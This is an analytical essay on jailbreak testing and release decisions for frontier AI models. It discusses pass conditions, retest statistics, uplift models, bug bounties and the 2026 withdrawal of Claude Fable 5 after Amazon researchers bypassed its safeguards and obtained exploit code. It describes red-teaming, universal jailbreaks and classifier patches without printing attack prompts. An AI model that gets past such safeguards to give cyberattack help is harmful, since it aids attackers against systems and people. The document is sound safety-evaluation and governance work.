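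Developers could release almost nothing if any successful jailbreak meant failure, as Davies's results at AISI showed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks even from GPT-5.6 Sol, although none of FAR.AI's prepared attacks worked on that model. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, extended Gödel's incompleteness theorems to prove that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Resilient Cyber's intuitive explanation is that people can phrase the same request in infinitely many ways, while the rules for catching it are finite. The proof shows that a way through always exists, but it doesn't show how long finding one takes, which a release test can measure.

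The opposite danger is a test that no developer can fail. After almost any break, a developer can argue that the jailbreak was narrow, that only an expert could have found it, that a patch has already blocked it, or that the answers were available elsewhere. Each argument may be true and relevant, but if the developer can choose among them after seeing the result, no result counts as a failure.

The developer and the testers can avoid both problems by agreeing beforehand which jailbreaks count as failures. In the worked example, they might agree that the model fails if anyone finds a universal jailbreak within 100 hours, or if two outside biologists judge that a single answer would get a novice past a major obstacle. They would record jailbreaks inside the safety margin but not count them as failures.

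Such a rule will sometimes produce a silly result, such as failing a model over an answer that everyone later agrees is harmless. Allowing some exceptions is therefore sensible, but the developer shouldn't grant them. Anthropic's one-way rule could be extended so that the developer may raise a grade on its own, but only an outside reviewer may lower one, with written reasons.

### Measuring harm against other models

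The excuse that other models can do the same thing deserves more attention, because Anthropic uses that comparison in its safeguards as well as its scale. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and thinks letting the model find and fix the rest is beneficial.

There is a strong case for comparing the help a jailbreak gives with what public tools already offer. If attackers can get the same help from a public tool, blocking that help barely slows them down but stops defenders from finding flaws in their own software. The security profession has long held that defenders gain more than attackers when flaws are found and reported responsibly. A developer that ignored the comparison would annoy many customers and add very little safety.

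Grading a jailbreak by what it adds for attackers causes problems when the capability is available elsewhere only because another developer's safeguards are weak. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models. Breaking A's model takes 200 hours, B's takes 100 and C's takes one. A jailbreak of A's model gives attackers almost nothing that they couldn't get from C, so A can grade it close to zero. If A and B both conclude that their safeguards are a waste of money and drop them, attackers have three easy targets. Repairing C's safeguards would originally have raised the time attackers need from one hour to at least 100, but now it wouldn't slow them down because they could use A's or B's model instead.

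A and B were each right about the effect of a single jailbreak, but they ignored the value of everyone having good safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. A jailbreak of a strong model therefore adds little risk while a weak one is available, but that is also a good reason to press the weak model's developer to improve its safeguards instead of accepting them as the baseline.

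The industry has known about this difficulty for some time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this "baselining challenge" an open question and suggested that practices shared across companies might help.

The baseline could reasonably treat open-weight models differently from closed ones. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which FAR.AI easily broke in *Security Stress Test*, so whatever attackers can do with it belongs in the baseline permanently. A closed model's developer can still fix its safeguards, so the baseline should leave out anything the model provides only after a jailbreak.

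Even this baseline would move quickly. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, a jailbreak's score for capability gain could drop from high to zero within about half a year, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model it works on had changed. Any severity grade should therefore include a date.

Graders need a further rule for techniques that work on many models. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring system from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, rates a technique as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. Graders using Anthropic's scale could reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If a new technique breaks ten models, each developer could point to the other nine and say that its own model adds nothing. To prevent this, graders should exclude from the baseline anything the same technique unlocks on other models.

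The right comparison also depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether to shut down a model today should count everything attackers can already use, including other companies' broken models, because a shutdown is pointless if attackers can quickly switch to another model. But when judging whether a developer has met its requirement, its rivals' weaker safeguards are a poor excuse. The requirement in the worked example covers help "beyond what internet search and other public tools provide", so the developer should specify before the test whether those tools include jailbroken models.

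### Refusing release, restricting access or patching

Withholding the model is the obvious response when the threat actor could find a universal jailbreak and the developer has no quick fix. It is also the most disruptive response, since everyone who wanted the model for harmless work has to wait.

A developer can restrict access instead. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, both built on the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, while only a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer. A developer could also keep the model public and remove help with one dangerous subject, sending those requests to a weaker model. But it would need classifiers to recognise the subject, and testers may have just shown that users can fool them. Restricting access avoids this weakness but requires good identity checks.

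Developers usually try patching first, as OpenAI did after AISI's tests in 2025. After the June report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic plans to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

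These responses can be combined. A developer could limit a model to vetted customers while working on a patch, then open it to everyone if the patched version passes a new test.

### How a patch can produce a false pass

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that works on all 12 requests in a test and sends the developer three examples. The developer trains its classifier on them, and the tester tries the three again. All three fail, so the developer reports that it has fixed the problem. If the tester had tried the other nine, seven might still have worked, because the classifier had learned to recognise the examples but not the method.

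A proper retest therefore has to cover more than the reported jailbreak. Testers should try the same technique on requests the developer hasn't seen, then vary the technique. Finally, they should search for a new jailbreak, ideally knowing how the patch works, and record how long it takes to find one. Only this last step shows whether the model has become harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% is good evidence that the new classifier handles the reported technique, but much weaker evidence that it will handle new ones.

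The retest should also include harmless requests, because several patches in a row can make the model much less useful to defenders. If the developer later removes some of the blocks to win users back, the old jailbreak may work again.

Repeated retests create a statistical problem of their own. Suppose testers find a flaw 80% of the time when one exists, and every patch leaves at least one other flaw. The testers then have a 20% chance of finding nothing in each round. If the developer keeps patching and retesting until it gets a clean result, its chance of getting one within five rounds is

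> 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

even though the model had a flaw in every round. The developer wouldn't have to cheat for this to happen. It would only have to stop testing at the first good result, which is what most people would do.

Limiting the number of rounds would help, as would a longer test after each failure. The developer should at least publish how many rounds it took to pass, because finding no jailbreak in the fifth round is much weaker evidence than finding none in the first.

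## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had no agreement with the US government about which jailbreaks would count as a failure. Three days later, the two disagreed about whether a bypass Amazon had found was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

### Thousands of hours of attacks before launch

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The case for offering Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its safeguards. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

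Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations had also found none on long agentic tasks. One outside partner sent single messages asking for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable never complied, even when the partner used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

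UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its brief first testing window. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government also tested the safeguards, and all the testing totalled thousands of hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

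AISI's partial success is probably the most informative of these results. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a rate of about one every 330 hours, and AISI made progress in a short time. If the test had been a release gate, AISI would have continued until it succeeded or reached an agreed limit. Anthropic launched without knowing whether AISI would have succeeded. Anthropic wanted any remaining universal jailbreak to be slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used one at scale, but the announcement did not say how many hours or dollars that meant.

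The announcement also defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards. This definition is harder to meet than the ten-question standard in Anthropic's earlier bounty, so finding no universal jailbreak rules out fewer kinds of jailbreak.

### Jailbreak claims that Anthropic disputed

Soon after launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted supporting screenshots that covered cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

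Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, public information. In its view, Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

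This may all be true, but nobody could check it from screenshots. Anthropic also used "jailbreak" narrowly, since training a model to refuse is itself a safeguard.

The bug-bounty company 0DIN ran its catalogue of known attacks against Fable 5 and counted 11 working jailbreaks, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. Either side could have cited these figures, which suggest that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors but that some known attacks still worked three days after launch. The count doesn't measure how dangerous any of the 11 jailbreaks were.

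0DIN named Pliny's post as the cause of the government's order, but Anthropic and the main news reports all attribute it to Amazon's findings.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic gave her a copy. In a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes, she said Fable had refused one request about deliberately insecure code and then complied with another. The researchers then did further steps by hand, she said. She considered this "the model working as intended" for defence, and said Anthropic was not paying her.

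Most of what the researchers obtained fits the category that Anthropic calls low-risk, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. But at least one answer contained exploit code, which the safeguards were supposed to block because Anthropic treats exploit development as a high-risk use. Anthropic's statement on 12 June mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account on 30 June also mentioned the exploit code.

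Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

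Accounts differ on whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

### The order of 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. A source at Anthropic said that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable.

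Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered many of Anthropic's employees. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

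### Why the government acted

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation, reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Sacks wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting the continued sale of a consumer product ahead of safety, and said the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly.

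In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official made the stronger technical claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The official also said that Anthropic's response had damaged trust. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned the company that this release would be the first test of Trump's 2 June executive order on AI.

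A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected.

Officials also had worries that had little to do with Amazon's report. One of Albergotti's sources said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group or how officials had learned of it, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. According to the Post, Anthropic had upset officials by giving access to Mythos to about 50 more organisations than the 111 the government had approved.

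If these reports are accurate, a better jailbreak test would have addressed only part of the government's concern. Officials may have thought Amazon's finding confirmed a view they already held.

### How security experts judged the order

Moussouris was the order's most prominent critic among people who had read the report. She wrote in a post, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the research and that defenders need every AI model to give this kind of help.

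Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that criminals would ignore export rules and that the government should focus on making systems harder to attack. He said he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. The example supports Anthropic's argument that Fable added little to what attackers already had, but it also raises doubts about the safeguards on Anthropic's other models.

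Few named security experts seem to have defended the order in public. The argument that the bypass was dangerous came mainly from unnamed officials, though Amazon's researchers and the other companies that called Washington evidently thought it was worth reporting. Moussouris's judgement carries weight because she had seen the evidence, but Anthropic chose to show it to her. It would have been more convincing if the government had also picked an outside expert to read the report and publish an opinion.

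Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government. Testers might also hesitate to report a vulnerability if they expect the report to shut down a product used by millions.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. It was unclear what would satisfy the government. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer can provide. Willison quoted a news report in which a source suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough instead.

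Over the following two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also tested whether other models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and all eight that it named could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

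This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe trying it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The extra false alarms affect ordinary coding and debugging, which account for a large part of the model's use.

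Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The new block may therefore do little to limit what users learn about the flaws in Amazon's report. It would matter more if someone could use the same technique to find flaws that are too difficult for Opus.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase. If the paraphrase is accurate, the government's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. That opinion can be consistent with the order, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw and officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded.

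On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reports that on 30 June Lutnick announced the end of the controls on both models. Fable 5 began to return the next day, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported.

Anthropic later relaxed some of its restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was released on 1 September with safeguards adjusted to allow vulnerability discovery but still block the same risky exchanges as before. Less than three months after the order, a newer public model apparently allowed something close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

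### What Anthropic promised on 30 June

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers.

Anthropic will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards so that others can test them. Officials will see its threat intelligence reports before publication. Third, the company will set up joint research teams and provide significant computing power for government testing. Finally, it will work with the government and other companies on a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

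Early access to the safeguards is probably the most useful of these, because government testers could find a bypass like Amazon's before millions of people were using the model. But Anthropic did not promise to wait for the testers to finish, or to delay a launch if they found a bypass. The commitments add testing but do not specify which results should stop a release. Anthropic said it wanted binding rules for all frontier developers, so it may have regarded the voluntary standard as a first step.

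### Two standards of proof

Anthropic held that a jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable only if it gave attackers substantial help they could not get from other models. The company had warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling models over narrow ones would halt almost all new releases. It also wanted the government to prove its case with technical facts, and said it had received only verbal evidence by the time of the order.

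The government seems to have thought that a credible report of a bypass justified the order for a model this capable, unless the developer quickly fixed the problem or paused access. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had done either. An official said that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

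There is a reasonable argument for such caution. If the bypass had given users access to Mythos's full abilities, waiting two weeks for a careful comparison could have allowed serious harm, while a pause of a few days would mostly have inconvenienced customers. But a precautionary pause needs a test for when to end it. This pause lasted 18 days, and for at least part of that time Anthropic apparently did not know what it had to show to end it.

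Several of the disagreements were about facts that somebody could have checked:

| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive work that weaker models can do | Trying the technique on prohibited tasks and on flaws that weaker models cannot find |
| Was there more than one serious finding? | Amazon and five other companies found a workaround | The government had received one potential jailbreak | The other companies' reports |
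| Had attackers used it? | Officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos | The White House had not raised this | Access records and stored conversations |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei declined to fix the problem | The company never refused and received no details | A written request and reply |

The first question mattered most, and outside experts could probably have answered it within days. The third should also have been easier to answer than usual, because Anthropic keeps conversations with these models for 30 days. On 12 June it should still have had nearly everything users had asked Fable since launch.

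Most of the evidence needed to check either side's claims is still not public. Neither Amazon's report nor CAISI's results appear to have been published, and the government has not publicly explained how it concluded that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full abilities. Outsiders also don't know how long Amazon's researchers worked, and a pass condition based on effort would require that information.

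### What an agreed pass condition would have changed

Suppose Anthropic and the government had agreed in May that Fable would fail if testers found a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, or if any jailbreak led it to find a serious flaw that no widely available model could find. Suppose they had also agreed that Anthropic would have three days to respond to a credible report.

This could have delayed the launch, because AISI would have had the full 200 hours to finish what it had started. If AISI had succeeded, Anthropic would have had to strengthen the safeguards before anyone at Amazon used the public model.

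If AISI had not succeeded, Amazon's report would have started the three-day period. CAISI could have tried the technique on harder flaws and compared the results with other models' results. Fable would have stayed available if Anthropic was right, perhaps without a new classifier that interferes with ordinary programming. If the official who spoke to Fox Business was right, Fable would have failed, and Anthropic could not have kept it online by calling the jailbreak narrow.

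The two sides would still have had to decide how to treat the exploit code. One working exploit might be enough for a failure under a rule that lists forbidden outputs, but it would matter very little under a rule based on uplift, because Haiku 4.5 could write it too. Either rule is defensible, though it's much easier to choose between them before a model has hundreds of millions of users.

A pass condition for jailbreaks would not have resolved the suspicions about China or the argument over who had access to Mythos. Even with one, the government might have restricted the models for those reasons. But it would have had to justify the order on those grounds, and Anthropic would have known that a new classifier would not end it.

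## From test results to a release decision that stays valid

Anyone who sets a pass condition of 200 hours has to explain why 200 is enough and 50 isn't. The answer depends on how long attackers would keep trying. Fifty hours might be enough if nearly all of them would give up after a week of failed jailbreaks, but if many would carry on for months, 200 hours would barely slow them down.

Clymer and colleagues make this comparison with an "uplift model", which converts a red team's effort curves, which plot requests answered against hours spent, into expected harm per year. They also propose rules for keeping the estimate current after release, since a single published jailbreak can quickly make it wrong.

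### From hours to expected attacks

The calculation compares three situations: nobody has the AI model, everyone has it without safeguards, and everyone has it with safeguards. For each one, the developer estimates how long an attack takes and how long attackers would keep working on it.

The numbers in this example are invented and are far higher than any serious estimate for biological weapons. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt a certain attack. Of these, 200 would spend six months or more on it, 100 between four and six months, and 700 between one and four months. Of those who put in the time needed, 1% succeed.

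| Situation | Time an attack takes | People who would work that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 6 months | 200 | 2 |
| AI model without safeguards | 1 month | 1,000 | 10 |
| AI model with safeguards | 4 months | 300 | 3 |

The AI model adds one expected success a year with its safeguards, and would add eight without them, to the two that would happen anyway. A developer that had set its limit at two extra successes could release the protected version.

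In the paper's notation, the risk in each situation is

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm from each success, *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time attackers spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Only *p*(*t*) differs between the three situations. In the example it jumps from zero to 1% once an attacker has spent enough time, while Clymer and colleagues let it rise gradually.

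The red team's results enter through a second equation:

> p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

The attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time it takes to get those answers past the safeguards. If the attack needs 90 answers and the attacker can use three a day, it takes 30 days with the unprotected model. If we estimate from the effort curves that evading the safeguards adds 90 days, the attacker needs 120 days to reach the same chance of success. In this calculation, safeguards only delay attackers, and they reduce harm because some attackers will give up rather than wait.

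The delay therefore has to be long compared with attackers' patience. The invented tester whose effort curve ended at 116 hours had done about three weeks of full-time work. If evading the safeguards took an attacker no more work than that, the attack would take about 1.7 months. Assuming that the 700 less patient people would give up at times spread evenly between one and four months, about 840 of the 1,000 would still finish, and 8.4 would be expected to succeed.

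Some results are clear enough to make most of these estimates unnecessary. In the example, the unprotected AI model saves an attacker five months, or roughly 870 hours of full-time work. If evading its safeguards takes longer than that, the attacker would do better without the AI model, no matter how many attackers there are or how patient they are. Clymer and colleagues accept that experts could judge such cases without a quantitative model.

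If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 90 days immediately shrink to almost nothing. An attack takes one month again, and expected successes return to ten a year until the developer blocks the jailbreak.

### Where the calculation is too simple

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false. They argue that a developer can adjust all of them to overstate the risk, which is safer than understating it.

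One assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same whatever the developer releases. But a capable AI model might encourage people who would never have tried otherwise. If it drew in another 1,000 people like the first 1,000, the expected total would be six successes despite the safeguards, and the AI model would have added four successes instead of one.

The calculation also assumes that AI affects the risk only by saving time, but AI might suggest a better plan or persuade someone to continue after a failure. On the other hand, the calculation treats an account ban only as lost time, although some people would stop because they feared the developer had reported them to the police.

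The limit on how many answers an attacker can use per day is reasonable for troubleshooting, because a problem such as a dead culture has to occur before the attacker can ask about it. The limit is less convincing for general instructions, which someone with a universal jailbreak could collect in an afternoon and still be using months after the developer had fixed the vulnerability.

### The claims in the safety case

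The risk estimate is one part of a longer argument. The safety case's main claim is that the AI model, with its safeguards, does not increase a class of risk above a set threshold. For that to be true, several other claims have to hold:

| Claim | Evidence from the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|
| The AI model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
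| The test requests represent what those novices would ask | Expert judgement |
| The released safeguards are at least as strong as the tested ones | A comparison of the two, which differ only in how often repairs run |
| The testers are on average more able than novices, with equal resources and good incentives | Hiring criteria, bonuses for breaks, no shares in the company |
| The AI model behaves the same way in tests and in public use | Experts' reasons for ruling out the ways it might differ |
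| The uplift model does not understate the risk, even if the safeguards suddenly fail | Expert judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its own policies |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its own policies, and the lack of outsiders able to remove them |

The first claim limits the argument to novices. In August 2026, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological and chemical weapons programmes. A developer worried about such attackers needs a separate argument that its safeguards will stop them, and evidence that its testers can match their skill.

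A company's own policies are weak evidence for the last two claims. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for some contractors for 11 months without any outsider having removed them. Logs showing which safeguards ran on which products would be much better evidence.

The claim that the tested requests are representative is weak when an attack can take many forms, as in cybersecurity. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are unusually easy or unusually close to harmless work. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. But a developer would need to show that this inference holds for its own safeguards, because AISI found that safeguards can be much weaker against some kinds of request than others.

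Hired testers are probably more skilled than most individual attackers. But a public of many millions includes a few people who are better than anyone the developer hired, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that novices can copy.

Estimates of rare harms are the hardest part to check. A developer can't run a trial to find out how many people will attempt a biological attack next year, or how many would give up after four months.

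### How far to trust estimates of rare harms

Righetti (2025) made a real estimate of this kind for GovAI in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers a scenario in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people could make such a virus, how many of them would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die.

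Suppose AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave similar median estimates of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

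The ranges are very wide, however. Righetti's estimate for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. If a government set its limit at 2% a year, a company could release the AI model without any safeguards under the central estimate, but not under the top of the range.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports survey estimates for all three situations in the uplift model. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, then fell to 0.4% with countermeasures. Those countermeasures included a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, so the survey can't show how much AI safeguards alone would reduce the risk.

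Experts can greatly overestimate how well novices will do with help from AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared forecasts with the result of an eight-week laboratory trial that gave 153 novices three core tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks, and the median virologist expected 40%. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

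The forecasters then barely changed their estimates of the danger. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 didn't change their answer. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using AI, so the small change is more reasonable than it sounds.

Experts have also underestimated what AI can do on written tests. Most of those in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' forecasters, by contrast, overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at a laboratory bench. A developer that relied on either group could have put seriously wrong numbers into its uplift model.

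Estimates of cyber risk have similar problems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, using AI systems in place of experts. At the current level of AI, the paper's highest estimate of the total risk is about 200 times its lowest.

Critics could reasonably conclude that nobody should base a release on such numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that policymakers shouldn't rely on assessments that lack a sound theory or rigorous methods, and called for more precise threat models and experiments with proper controls. The laboratory trial was one such experiment, and its surprising result supports the criticism.

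Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain calculation is generally more helpful than none, provided that people treat it with caution when a decision depends on its details. They also warn against making every input pessimistic to deal with the uncertainty, because overly cautious evaluations risk raising false alarms and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. Righetti adds that putting numbers on each step shows where experts disagree.

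The numbers are more reliable for comparisons than as absolute levels. If the 1% success rate in the invented example were ten times too high, the expected successes would be 0.2, 1 and 0.3, but the safeguards would still remove seven-eighths of the risk that the AI model adds. A wrong guess about attackers' patience would matter more, because it would change the comparison too. A developer should therefore report which inputs could reverse its decision if they were wrong, and how large the error would have to be.

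### Three policies for keeping risk below the threshold

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer three policies. The developer tests before release, and does not release the model if the estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps testing for as long as the model is available, with testers who may search for months. It also improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access before the estimate crosses the threshold.

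The developer gives itself a month to act. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their attacks.

Those three months depend on the simulation's settings. In the invented example, the danger would come sooner because some attackers are already partway through their attempts. Someone two months into a four-month attempt has done half the work, and with a public jailbreak the other half takes two weeks. The table gives the expected number of successful attempts before the developer closes the jailbreak. It assumes that attempts start evenly through the year and that every attacker hears about the jailbreak immediately.

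| Days until the fix | Expected successes in that time | Expected successes if the safeguards had held |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 0.25 |

The rate in the first month is much higher than the long-run rate of ten a year, because people who started at different times all finish together. A one-month grace period would be too long here, but the 24-hour repairs that Clymer and colleagues assume would prevent nearly all the extra harm.

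Repair times vary in practice. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT agent within one business day. Anthropic answered Amazon's report on Fable 5 with a new classifier in less than three weeks, though the model was offline for most of that time. Restricting access is faster. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within about five hours of receiving the government's letter.

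The response time that matters starts when attackers get the jailbreak, which may be well before the developer hears of it. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release. They also suggest a way to test repairs when testers rarely find a jailbreak. The developer takes one that someone has found, makes several variations and gives each to a different tester. The developer can then measure how often the repair process stops a jailbreak after its first few uses, without waiting for several independent discoveries.

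### Bounties and disclosure programmes after release

Bug bounties are the most common way to keep testing a released model. OpenAI's bounties have gradually become more continuous. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened after ChatGPT agent became available and asked for one prompt that would make it answer ten biological and chemical questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five questions and covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If nobody had won, the result would have shown little about GPT-5.5 in other products.

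In July 2026, OpenAI turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). The programme's target changes with each new model. After 27 July, OpenAI paid only for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, even if many customers were still using GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the newest model with the same classifiers that customers face. The company also checks whether its monitoring detects their attacks, which matters because an uplift model requires an estimate of how quickly an attacker would lose an account.

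Both top rewards exceed the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume a novice attacker can spend. Someone selling a jailbreak would therefore earn more from the developer than from any one novice, though they could still sell it to several. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls low enough that a novice might pay it.

To update a risk estimate from a bounty's results, though, a developer also needs to know how many hours participants spent and how far the unsuccessful ones got. Successful jailbreaks alone can show that the old estimate was wrong, but not what the new one should be.

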